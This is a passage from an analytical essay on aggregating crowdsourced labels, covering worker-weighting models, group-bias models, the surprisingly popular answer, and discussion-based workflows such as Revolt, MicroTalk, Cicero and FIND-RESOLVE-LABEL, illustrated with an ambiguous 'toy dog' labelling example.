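independent workers. As n grows, this number approaches 1/γ. Aksu gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share is about as variable as that of ten independent voters. In the mixed data set γ is about 0.36, so nine workers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones and no number of workers is equivalent to more than 2.8.

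The figure of 2.8 effective voters describes the spread of the vote, not how accurate the labels can get. Suppose all workers label 65% of the items correctly, and each worker has a 0.54 probability of being right on each of the other 35%. Average accuracy is still about 84% and γ is still about 0.36, so the effective number of voters is the same as in the earlier example. But p is now above one half for every item, so a large enough crowd would get every item right, compared with 80% in that example. Correlation means that more workers are needed, but it makes the majority vote of a large crowd fail only on items where the shared cause leads most workers to the wrong label.

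Language models that vote on an answer can fail in the same way. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training and prompts that the models share.

### Weighting workers by their estimated accuracy

Because a majority can be wrong while a minority is right, giving better workers more weight can improve on a simple majority vote. If workers err independently and the requester knows how accurate each one is, the best weight for a worker with accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who tosses a coin gets zero. One 90% worker therefore outvotes five 60% workers.

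The difficulty is finding out how accurate the workers are without gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) calls theirs the most popular model in the crowdsourcing literature. The procedure, as Ipeirotis (2011) summarises it in slides for a talk, has four steps:

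1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that worker's error rates, separately for "yes" items and "no" items.
3. Work out each item's most probable label again, this time weighting the votes by the estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Weighting votes by worker reliability works well against isolated bad workers. Ipeirotis's example is a worker who labelled pornographic websites as suitable for a general audience. Nine other workers had labelled the same sites, so their answers revealed the problem and the procedure could discount that worker's votes.

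The procedure can also be applied when several workers interpret the instructions the same way. A requester has 100 images and wants toy dogs excluded, but the instructions don't mention toys. Six inclusive workers count toys as dogs, and three strict workers do not. None of them makes accidental errors.

| Images | Number | Six inclusive workers | Three strict workers | Requester's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
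| Real dogs | 40 | dog | dog | dog |
| Toy dogs | 20 | dog | no dog | no dog |
| Other objects | 40 | no dog | no dog | no dog |

The majority vote in step 1 labels 60 images "dog", including all 20 toys. In step 2, the strict workers match the provisional label on 40 of those 60 images, so they score 67% on "dog" items, while the inclusive workers score 100%. All nine workers score 100% on the 40 "no dog" items.

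Step 3 then re-estimates each toy's label. If the toy were a dog, three workers who miss a third of all dogs would have missed another one, which is unsurprising. If it were not a dog, six workers with no record of calling anything else a dog would all have done so. The estimated probability of that is zero, so every toy keeps the label "dog". Because no label has changed, the procedure stops. The same twenty images are wrong as after the majority vote, but the output now also appears to provide independent evidence that the six inclusive workers are more reliable.

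The scores can do further damage if the requester uses them to manage workers. The inclusive workers are right on all 100 images and the strict workers on 80 when judged against the provisional labels, but these figures are reversed when judged against the requester's intent. Dropping the lowest scorers would therefore remove the three strict workers, who were the only ones to understand what the requester wanted.

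The problem may be starting from the majority vote. If the procedure starts from the requester's own labels instead, it also stops immediately, but with every label right. It estimates that the strict workers make no mistakes and that the inclusive workers label a third of the "no dog" items as dogs. Both solutions are self-consistent, so it might help to try several starting points and keep the solution that best fits the votes.

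Dawid and Skene's method also favours the larger group. It looks for the solution with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes given the estimated labels and error rates. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is −181.9 for the wrong solution, in which three workers are unreliable, and −296.4 for the right one, in which six are. The votes are less probable when more workers have to be unreliable, so the method treats the smaller group as unreliable.

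The procedure also gives each worker one pair of error rates for the entire data set, though a worker may be reliable on some kinds of item and unreliable on others. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case in which some workers are experts on one type of item but know nothing about another. In this case, the error of Dawid and Skene's method falls no faster than polynomially in the number of items, whereas the error of a plain majority vote falls exponentially. A more flexible model would have to estimate the workers' types as well as the labels. Majority voting is better suited to this case than to the toy dogs example, because errors from a lack of knowledge can cancel out, while errors from a shared misreading do not.

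### Allowing for item difficulty

If the trouble is that workers do worse on some items than on others, a model could estimate how hard each item is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced such a model, GLAD, which stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". The probability that a worker labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

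where α is the worker's expertise and 1/β is the item's difficulty. Expertise can take any value, but β must be positive.

In this model, therefore, a competent worker's accuracy falls towards 50% as items get harder, but never below it. A worker with α = 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 73% when β is 0.5 and 55% when β is 0.1. Whitehill and colleagues describe an infinitely difficult image as "very ambiguous", one on which even the most proficient worker has an even chance. That describes a blurred photograph well, but not a toy dog, which workers who count toys as dogs get wrong every time.

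GLAD allows accuracy below one half when α is negative. Whitehill and colleagues call such workers adversarial, a group that includes people with a consistent misunderstanding as well as malicious ones. But α is the same for every item, so no value of it can make someone right about real dogs and systematically wrong about toy ones. A worker with negative α would get most Labradors and aeroplanes wrong too, whereas the inclusive workers are right about 80 of the 100 images.

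The way GLAD combines votes shows what estimating difficulty can achieve. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the logarithm of the odds that an item is a dog is

β × (sum of α for workers who answered "dog" − sum of α for workers who answered "no dog")

Because β is positive, it can change how certain the result is but not which label wins. GLAD might mark the toys as doubtful, which would help a requester who looked at the doubtful items. It would still label the toys "dog" unless the three strict workers had more total expertise than the six inclusive ones.

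Weighted voting can recover a minority reading only when the workers who share the requester's reading are also better at the rest of the task. If the inclusive workers were careless with the other 80 images, their α would fall, and the strict minority might outweigh them on the toys. In the example, though, everyone labels those 80 images perfectly, so the only evidence about skill comes from the toys, where the strict workers appear to be wrong.

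GLAD has made fewer errors than majority voting in tests where the problem was that some items were hard to label. In one simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, half of the 1,000 images were hard. Good workers labelled 95% of the hard images correctly, and bad workers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of all the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. Even the bad workers were right more than half the time, so the simulation did not include a shared misreading.

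The researchers also asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, a distinction that depends on a muscle around the eyes. Two certified experts supplied the gold labels for 160 images. GLAD matched their labels on 125 images (78.1%) and majority vote on 115 (71.9%). GLAD disagreed with the experts on the other 35, although the workers had supplied an average of 22 labels per image. With so many labels, isolated slips are unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. Some may come from mistaken cues that the workers shared, and some from errors in the gold labels, since the distinction is hard even for experts.

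### Allowing for group biases

Another approach uses information about who the workers are. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) examined Wikipedia comments that had each been judged for toxicity by about ten workers. Native English speakers answered "toxic" 16.9% of the time and non-native speakers 11.8% on comments that both groups had labelled. Workers over 30 answered "toxic" 15.1% of the time and younger workers 12.5%.

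Majority voting can enlarge such gaps. Suppose each worker labels 60% of the comments written by one group "toxic" and 40% of those written by another, a gap of 20 percentage points. If nine workers vote independently, the majority labels 73.3% of the first group's comments "toxic" and 26.7% of the second's, a gap of about 47 points. Singer and colleagues derive a general upper bound on the gap and conclude that majority vote is "a bias accumulator rather than a filter" in small crowds whose biases point the same way.

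Liu and colleagues built GroupAnno, a model that estimates how often each worker answers "yes" when the true label is "yes", and "no" when it is "no". They assumed that a worker's rates resemble those of the worker's demographic groups, which helps when the worker has labelled only a few items. On two simulated data sets with known answers, GroupAnno's labels were right 92.5% and 92.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% and 75.1% for majority voting. A similar model without the groups reached 91.1% and 91.6%, so most of the improvement came from modelling individual workers. On transcripts of real meetings, GroupAnno's labels were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for majority voting.

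GroupAnno can correct a shared reading only if that reading differs between demographic groups and the requester collects the relevant demographic details. There is some reason to expect such differences in labels for toxicity, where experience and fluency affect what people notice, but little reason to expect them in labels for toy dogs.

Even if every inclusive worker were under 30 and every strict worker over 30, the model could show only that younger workers answer "dog" more often, not whether they answer it too often. Similarly, native speakers labelling the Wikipedia comments may catch insults that others miss or may object to harmless remarks, and a demographic split would not show which.

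GroupAnno, like Dawid and Skene's procedure, starts from the workers' votes to estimate the correct labels. Liu and colleagues also used majority labels as the truth when they first measured each worker's bias. If most workers shared a bias, this would treat their biased labels as correct and make the workers without that bias appear biased.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can choose a minority answer without any record of the voters' accuracy. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

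The main example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered, since they can see why others would be misled. As a result, "no" gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average, so the rule selects "no", which is correct.

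Asking people how confident they are does not achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues demonstrate this with two mathematical models, one for the Philadelphia question and one for whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The people in the models are ideal reasoners who draw the right conclusions from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
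| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, and only the predictions distinguish them. Any rule that used only votes and confidence would give both questions the same answer, so it would get one of them wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove that this problem is general.

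In tests with real people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one set that Mechanical Turk workers answered. Those workers mostly predicted that other people's answers would split almost evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves.

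To guarantee the right answer, Prelec and colleagues assume that people know how the vote would split if "yes" were correct and how it would split if "no" were. They also assume that people's answers depend on evidence about which answer is correct. The Philadelphia question satisfies the second assumption reasonably well, because the location of the state capital affects what people have learned and therefore how they vote.

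The requester's unstated intent has no such effect. Workers who see only "Is there a dog in this image?" will vote the same way on a toy whether the requester wants toys in or out. Ideal respondents would correctly predict a two-thirds vote for "dog", so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Real workers may predict badly. Suppose the two-thirds who count toys as dogs expect 90% of people to answer "dog", and the rest expect 70%. The average prediction is 83% but the actual share is 67%, so the rule selects "no dog". The car company that wants toys excluded and the toy shop that wants them included would both get this label because workers misjudged one another, and it would be wrong for the toy shop.

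The rule could still help if some workers had real evidence of the intent. For example, a few might recognise the requester from earlier tasks, know that it builds navigation software, and realise that most workers don't know this. They would be like the people who have heard of Harrisburg.

### Why votes do not reveal intent

Suppose the car company and the toy shop, which need different labels for toy dogs, post the same question and images to the same nine workers. Both receive the same answers, six to three for "dog" on every toy. Any rule that works from the votes alone must give both the same labels, so its labels for the toys will be wrong for one of them. Adding workers or using a more elaborate formula does not help.

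Bayes' theorem makes the point exactly. After seeing the votes, the odds that the requester wants toys included are

(odds before seeing the votes) × (probability of these votes if toys are in) / (probability of these votes if toys are out)

If the workers have only the question and the images, the two probabilities are equal, so the votes do not change the odds. The votes do show that the workers split into two groups over toys. A model with three categories instead of two could separate the toys from the real dogs, but it could not determine whether the toys belong under "dog" or "no dog".

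The best defence of majority voting in these cases is that requesters often mean what most people mean. If somebody asks for pictures of dogs without further details, the majority's understanding of the word is a sensible guess at what they want. But the votes can't show that requesters share the majority's understanding, and this assumption is least reliable for requesters with an unusual purpose. Jury theorems also require a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness, and the theorems apply only once somebody has resolved the ambiguity.

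The requester can do so by supplying gold labels, which both Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD can use. Whitehill and colleagues describe holding the labels fixed for images whose true answer is known, to improve the other estimates. But it matters a great deal which items the requester labels.

Suppose the requester labels 20 images, ten of real dogs and ten of other objects, and uses them to estimate each worker's error rates, adding one imaginary answer of each kind so that no probability is exactly zero. All nine workers label these images correctly, so they receive equal weight. Assuming even odds beforehand, the calculation then puts the odds that a new toy is a dog at 1,331 to 1, so the 20 gold labels have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

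If the requester replaces five of the ten other objects with toy dogs and labels them "no dog", the inclusive workers get those five wrong and their "dog" votes lose most of their weight. The strict workers still get every item right. For a new toy with the same nine votes, six of them for "dog", the odds become about 35 to 1 in favour of "no dog", which is the label the requester wants. But the requester has to notice that toys are a borderline case before adding them to the sample.

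## Asking workers to explain, reconsider and sort disputed items

A requester who has not thought of toy dogs can learn about them from the workers, because some workers will count toys as dogs and others won't. Chang and colleagues designed a system called Revolt that looks for such disputes and records what they are about. The requester writes no detailed guidelines beforehand and decides about borderline cases only after seeing which ones turn up. The process has four steps:

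1. Three workers label each item independently, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".
2. If all three give the same definite answer, the item keeps that label. Otherwise the workers explain their answers in writing.
3. The workers read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into categories, which they name.
4. The requester labels each category, and every item in it takes that label.

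Suppose the item is a picture of a robot dog. One worker answers "yes" because it is shaped like a dog, another answers "no" because it isn't alive, and a third is not sure. The workers might put it in a category called "robot dogs". A car company could then label that category "no dog" and a toy shop could label it "dog", using the same votes and categories. A requester whose idea of a dog changed halfway through the project could relabel the category instead of going back through hundreds of images.

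### Revolt, written guidelines and re-voting

Chang and colleagues tested Revolt on eight tasks. They used four data sets and scored each one against two intents, so the same item could belong in the category under one intent but not the other. Workers disputed between 12% and 27% of the items, depending on the task.

The researchers compared Revolt with labelling without guidelines, labelling with comprehensive guidelines, and re-voting, in which workers read the explanations and then voted again instead of sorting the items. Accuracy on two of the eight tasks was as follows:

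| Task | No guidelines | Comprehensive guidelines | Re-voting | Revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, first intent | 84.3% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| Travel, first intent | 75.9% | 87.0% | 78.7% | 88.0% |

Comprehensive guidelines raised accuracy on all eight tasks. On the travel task, they cut the number of wrong labels by nearly half. This means that many of the original errors came from workers not knowing what the requester wanted.

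Re-voting did not significantly improve accuracy, which on the cars task was 2.3 percentage points lower than with no guidelines. Workers could read why others had answered differently, but none of them knew what the requester wanted, so a good argument for counting toys as dogs would be just as persuasive if the requester wanted toys left out.

Without guidelines, the workers' labels for the same images also fitted one intent better than the other. As with the car company and the toy shop, one set of labels cannot fully suit both intents. If the intents differ on 20% of the images, the labels' average accuracy across the two cannot exceed 90%. Revolt avoids this limit because the requester can label the categories differently for each intent.

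The two methods that improved accuracy both used information from the requester, guidelines in one and category labels in the other. Re-voting only gave workers more of one another's opinions.

The comparison gives Revolt an advantage, however, because Chang and colleagues used the gold labels to simulate the requester's decisions. A real requester wouldn't have those answers, and could misunderstand a category's name or judge it by a few untypical items. Such mistakes could easily erase Revolt's lead over comprehensive guidelines, which is only one or two points in the table. Its lead over labelling without guidelines is much larger, at 6 points for cars and 12 for travel.

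Revolt also cost more than ordinary labelling. Chang and colleagues argue that requesters can recover the expense by reusing the categories when they want a different boundary. This is convincing for requesters who expect to change the boundary, but less so for those who need only one set of labels. The collaboration seems worth paying for, because a version of Revolt without it was less accurate and more expensive.

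In a follow-up with practitioners, 93 of 300 items received inconsistent labels. A requester could examine 93 items one by one, but not the 31,000 that the same rate would produce in a collection of 100,000. If workers sort the disputed items into categories, the requester can make one decision per category, provided that each category contains only items the requester would treat the same way.

### Arguing from written rules

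Discussion has improved labels in several other experiments, and in most of them the workers had written rules to discuss. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were not obvious. Working somewhere didn't count as living there, but workers could assume that anyone who had held national office had lived in that country. So a sentence that only mentioned "Botswana's President Ian Khama" justified a "yes". A worker who answered "no" because the sentence didn't mention a home had missed this rule, and another worker could point it out.

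In the basic version of MicroTalk, a worker answers a question, writes a justification, reads an earlier participant's argument for the opposite answer, and can then change the answer. On ten hard sentences, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while those who also justified and reconsidered their answers were right 71% of the time. Workers who had to write justifications were already right 66% of the time before they read any counterargument, perhaps because having to give a reason made them check the rules again.

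The full workflow asks for justifications and reconsideration only where they are needed, and keeps only workers whose justifications score highly on a readability formula that measures complexity. On 20 hard sentences, it reached 84% accuracy. For the same money, majority voting reached 58% and a method that weighted workers by their estimated accuracy reached 64%. Extra voters didn't help, because the vote had settled after three or four workers and accuracy never rose above 65%. (Pradhan and colleagues summarise this cost comparison the other way round, as a win for simply collecting more labels, but Drapeau and colleagues report that MicroTalk won.)

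One reason to be cautious about these figures is that the correct answer to all 20 sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers readier to say "yes" would have raised accuracy, even if their reasoning was no better. Another is that, in an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good one.

When the researchers wrote better-written counterarguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. But the changes were not significantly more likely to be in the right direction.

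### Live conversation

Workers who write their arguments in advance cannot respond to another worker's particular mistake. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) therefore paired workers who disagreed and had them talk in a live chat. After each conversation, a worker could talk to another partner who had a different answer. A lone worker who is right then has a chance to convince the others one at a time, and anyone they convince can persuade more people.

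Chen and colleagues used the same kind of question about where people had lived, including the 20 sentences from MicroTalk. They rewrote the guidelines as five short rules with names, such as "NonCountry", that workers could cite in conversation. They also trained the workers to recognise a good justification and admitted only those who answered every test question correctly. (They had tried MicroTalk's readability filter in a pilot and found that it did not improve quality.)

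Live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for MicroTalk's single counterargument. After the researchers combined the workers' answers and adjusted for the difference in cost, live discussion's advantage was about 5 points.

Among workers who changed their answers during the chats, 79% did so because an argument convinced them, 18% because they learned something about the rules, and 3% because the pair agreed on what a concept in the question meant. A typical argument applied a rule to the sentence. For example, one worker pointed out that Louisiana is not a country. Workers used the rule names in 70% of the chats. In pilot tests, arguments that referred to the guidelines had been more persuasive than others, but in the main experiment, conversations in which workers cited a rule by name were no more likely to end in agreement.

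A second experiment used word puzzles based on the board game Codenames. In one practice puzzle, workers had to choose whichever of "business", "card" and "knot" related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer was "card", because "business" relates to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. The researchers had checked with test players that each puzzle had one best answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, although the experiment involved only 12 workers and seven puzzles. The workers started with different answers, but they all knew what would make an answer correct, and someone who had forgotten that knots measure speed would probably accept the point at once.

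Live discussion is slow. Each conversation about where someone had lived took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes replacing the human partner with a language model that asks Socratic questions, so workers don't have to wait for another person.

What workers learn in conversation may not carry over to the next item. After the discussions, Chen and colleagues gave workers new questions to answer alone. Workers who had discussed earlier questions were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had discussed nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. If discussion resolves only the item discussed, a data set with thousands of similar items needs either thousands of conversations or a written rule.

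Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that someone who only needs training data may do better to spend the money on more labels, even if they are imperfect. This advice is reasonable when the errors are random, but not when workers share a misreading.

### Which disputes workers can settle

Schaekermann and colleagues compared a task with written definitions to one without them. In the first, workers judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived or died in a place. In the second, they judged whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The researchers put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each dispute by text chat in two rounds. Each member then gave a final answer privately and could declare the item irresolvable.

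Discussion improved accuracy on the task about people and places, the only one for which the researchers had correct answers. In two comparison groups, workers reconsidered their answers without discussion, one group with no new information and the other after learning who had agreed and disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably, so reconsidering alone does not seem to explain the benefit of discussion. But the groups had only 26 and 24 members, so the study could have missed a small effect. The accuracy figures also exclude answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", which may remove some of the hardest cases.

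The researchers used logistic regression to estimate what made a group more or less likely to agree. The coefficient for a fuzzy definition was −1.45, so if everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of agreement were e^(−1.45), or 0.23, times what they would be if nobody did. For disputes that workers put down to personal taste, the multiplier was 0.12.

These reasons do not establish that fuzzy definitions prevent agreement, because the workers gave them after the discussion. A group that had failed to agree might then have blamed the definition.

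Workers' comments fit the simpler interpretation. One said the answer became clear because "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn". Others said their groups failed to agree because they had no instructions on what makes a review sarcastic. Yet after the model controlled for the reasons workers gave and the other factors, disputes about sarcasm were not significantly less likely to end in agreement than disputes about places. People can evidently agree without a written definition, but the researchers had no correct answers for the sarcasm disputes, so they could not check whether the groups had agreed on the right one.

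Payment may also have encouraged agreement, because Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer. Even so, groups that began with a two-to-one split were about as likely to adopt the minority's answer or stay divided as to adopt the majority's.

### Why rules make the difference

The best explanation of these results is that discussion works when workers have a rule to argue from. If one worker has overlooked a rule, or a detail it applies to, another can point it out. If there is no rule, workers can only explain where they would prefer the category to end. In both the re-voting in Chang and colleagues' experiment and the reconsidering in MicroTalk, workers read other people's reasons and could change their answers, but MicroTalk's workers had learned the requester's rules.

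Discussion helps experts too when they have overlooked something. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently, then discussed those they disagreed on. They reached complete agreement in nearly all cases. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% moved towards finding a contradiction, which suggests that one expert had at first overlooked it.

Annotators can notice the same words in a post and still label it differently. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had highlighted the words that led to their decision, and the study measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both had marked divided by the number either had marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least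 0.3, and some had marked exactly the same words. Highlights overlapped about as much in pairs who disagreed about the label as in pairs who agreed. Pointing to the offending word would not settle such a dispute, because both people have already seen it and differ about how bad it has to be to count as hate.

The explanation depends on comparing studies that differ in other ways, because none of these experiments gave the same disputed items to one group with a rule and another without. For example, Drapeau and colleagues chose sentences that workers found especially hard, and Chen and colleagues trained their workers in how to argue.

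Workers can also discuss disputed items and write their own guidelines. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) first had people rate items in a way that separated two kinds of uncertainty. Some items left individual raters unsure, usually for lack of context, so the researchers supplied more information. On other items, raters were confident but disagreed, so a new group discussed the items and wrote guidelines for them. Among the tenth of items with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% when people rated the similarity of two words and by 11.2% when they rated the toxicity of comments. Adding context to every item, instead of only those that left raters unsure, slightly increased disagreement.

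These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and a group may agree on a rule that the requester would reject. The requester has to supply the rule or approve it.

Meetings partway through a project can bring the requester's rules back into the discussion. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes graduate students who labelled parts of citizens' contributions to a public consultation as statements, premises or solutions. A third of the way through the work, four of the five students attended a meeting about difficulties and disputed cases. Median accuracy then rose from 63% to 77%, but mean accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. The study had no comparison group without a meeting, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

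### What disputes leave hidden

Revolt sends an item to the requester only if at least one worker dissents or is unsure. If three workers misread an item the same way and none is unsure, it keeps the wrong label without further review.

The size of this blind spot depends on how common the misreading is. Suppose a share q of workers misread a certain kind of item, nobody answers "not sure", and the requester labels every disputed item correctly. All three workers will misread an item with probability q³, and Revolt will get the rest right:

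| Workers who misread the item | Disputed items | Majority vote right | Revolt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.0% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| 90% | 27.0% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Revolt does far better than majority voting whenever some workers share the requester's reading, but it catches fewer errors as the misreading spreads.

A requester can reduce the problem by using disputed items to identify ambiguous categories, then searching the undisputed items for more examples. For example, 90% of workers might count toys as dogs in a collection that contains 20 toys. If three different workers label each toy, the chance that no toy is disputed is only about 0.2%, so the requester will almost certainly see a "toy dogs" category. But if the same three workers label everything and each treats all toys the same way, there is a 73% chance that no toy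 is disputed and the requester never sees the category. Spreading the items over many workers therefore helps, even when the number of votes per item stays the same.

The "not sure" option could expose some shared misreadings, but workers are not good at predicting when other people will see an item differently. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict whether others would agree with them. On the task with written definitions, their predictions were 61% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. On the sarcasm task, they did no better than chance. On each task, workers expected most people to disagree with them in fewer than 1% of their predictions.

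Recent systems that use language models in place of crowd workers have the same weakness. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the experts' guidelines. They measured disagreement about each remark as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. If all six models choose different labels, D is 1. A three-to-three split gives 0.39 and a single dissenter 0.25. If all six choose the same label, D is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

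The researchers then asked experts to label remarks with high disagreement and explain their decisions, and a language model used the explanations to revise the guidelines. Models that followed the revised guidelines matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they followed guidelines that the experts had developed themselves over six months. Labelling disputed remarks was a useful way to spend the experts' time, and their explanations became rules that applied to thousands of other remarks.

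The experts' input was essential. When He and colleagues tried two automatic methods of rewriting the guidelines without gold labels, accuracy was lower than with the unrevised draft. They point out that a model proposing a revision on its own has no information about which side of a boundary the experts consider correct.

The system selects remarks by their disagreement score, so a remark that all six models misread in the same way has the lowest possible priority. To find such remarks, a requester has to use a method that doesn't depend on disagreement, such as asking workers to search for borderline items before labelling begins.

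## Adding clarified examples to the instructions before labelling

Pradhan and colleagues designed a procedure called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL to clarify instructions before anyone labels the data. One group of workers searches the web for items that the instructions leave unclear. The requester decides how to label some of them, and a new group of workers sees those decisions while labelling the real data.

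The procedure asks workers for unclear cases directly, whereas Revolt waits for them to disagree. A worker who counts toy dogs as dogs may still realise that other people wouldn't, and one such worker is enough to bring toys to the requester's attention. If one worker in ten would think of toys when asked for an unclear case, the chance that at least one of 15 workers will is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

### The three stages

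In the FIND stage, workers search Google Images for a picture where the answer to "Is there a dog in this image?" is ambiguous. They upload it and add a concept tag, a short name for the kind of borderline case it represents, such as "robot dog". Writing the tag makes workers justify their choice, and the tag can later explain the case to other workers.

In the RESOLVE stage, the requester marks each picture "yes" or "no" with a click, or leaves it out, and doesn't have to write anything. In the LABEL stage, the system adds the marked examples to the original instructions, with the "yes" examples first, and new workers label the data. The requester can try the new instructions on a sample and return to the FIND stage if the labels are still poor.

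In pilot tests, the request to find ambiguous examples was unclear to some workers, who sent pictures that would be ambiguous to anyone, such as results from a web search for "ambiguous image". The researchers had to show workers one example, such as a toy dog, but some workers then sent more toy dogs. In the final version, the researchers asked for cases that differed from the example and were specific to the question.

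Workers also found cases that the researchers had not thought of. One was the Chihuahua, tagged "toy dog", which led the researchers to add a question about toy dogs to the experiment. Another was a photograph of Dog the Bounty Hunter, a reality television star, which the researchers took for spam until they discovered who he was. A requester who rejected odd submissions too quickly could lose useful ones.

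### Whether searchers should see one another's finds

Pradhan and colleagues compared two ways of running the search, with 15 workers in each. In one, the workers searched independently. In the other, each worker saw everything that earlier workers had found. The researchers then judged the results themselves:

| | Searching independently | Seeing earlier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid examples of ambiguity | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
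| Distinct kinds of ambiguity | 4 | 6 |
| Kinds likely to matter in practice | 4 | 5 |

A hot dog, for example, is a valid and distinct case, but hardly anyone would be unsure how to label it.

Pradhan and colleagues suggest that seeing a variety of cases helps workers explore further. The numbers fit a simpler explanation, that earlier finds helped workers understand what to look for. About the same share of valid examples introduced a new kind of ambiguity in both groups (4 of 9 and 6 of 14).

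The number of useful kinds differed by only one, and even the difference in valid examples is uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if there were no real effect. The test treats the 15 finds as independent, but workers who could see earlier finds formed a single chain, so one good or bad example near the start could have influenced everyone after it.

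### Six tasks and five versions of the instructions

To test whether the examples improved labels, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions, each with two possible intents. Workers weren't told the intent and had to infer it from any examples in the instructions. For "Is there a dog in this image?", one intent covered only dogs, and the other also included wolves and foxes, for a model that avoids animals. For "Is there a fake dog in this image?", one covered animals that people mistake for dogs, and the other covered objects that represent dogs. For "Is there a toy dog in this image?", one covered small breeds, and the other covered children's toys.

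All six tasks used the same set of 40 images, which ranged from Labradors and aeroplanes to robots, statues and a dog-shaped cloud. The workers were Americans on Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 95% of their work accepted. Each worker saw one of five versions of the instructions:

- the question alone
- the question with randomly chosen examples
- the question with pictures of borderline cases
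- the question with the concept tags for those cases
- the question with both pictures and tags

All the examples came with the requester's answer. Nine workers completed each version of each task, and their accuracy was as follows:

| Task and what counts as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Borderline pictures | Tags | Pictures and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dog: dogs, including small breeds | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
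| 1b. Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| 2a. Fake dog: wolves and foxes | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| 2b. Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| 3a. Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| 3b. Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 96.6% |

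These percentages fit 324 answers for each version, which is nine workers times 36 images. Pradhan and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other four of the 40 images.

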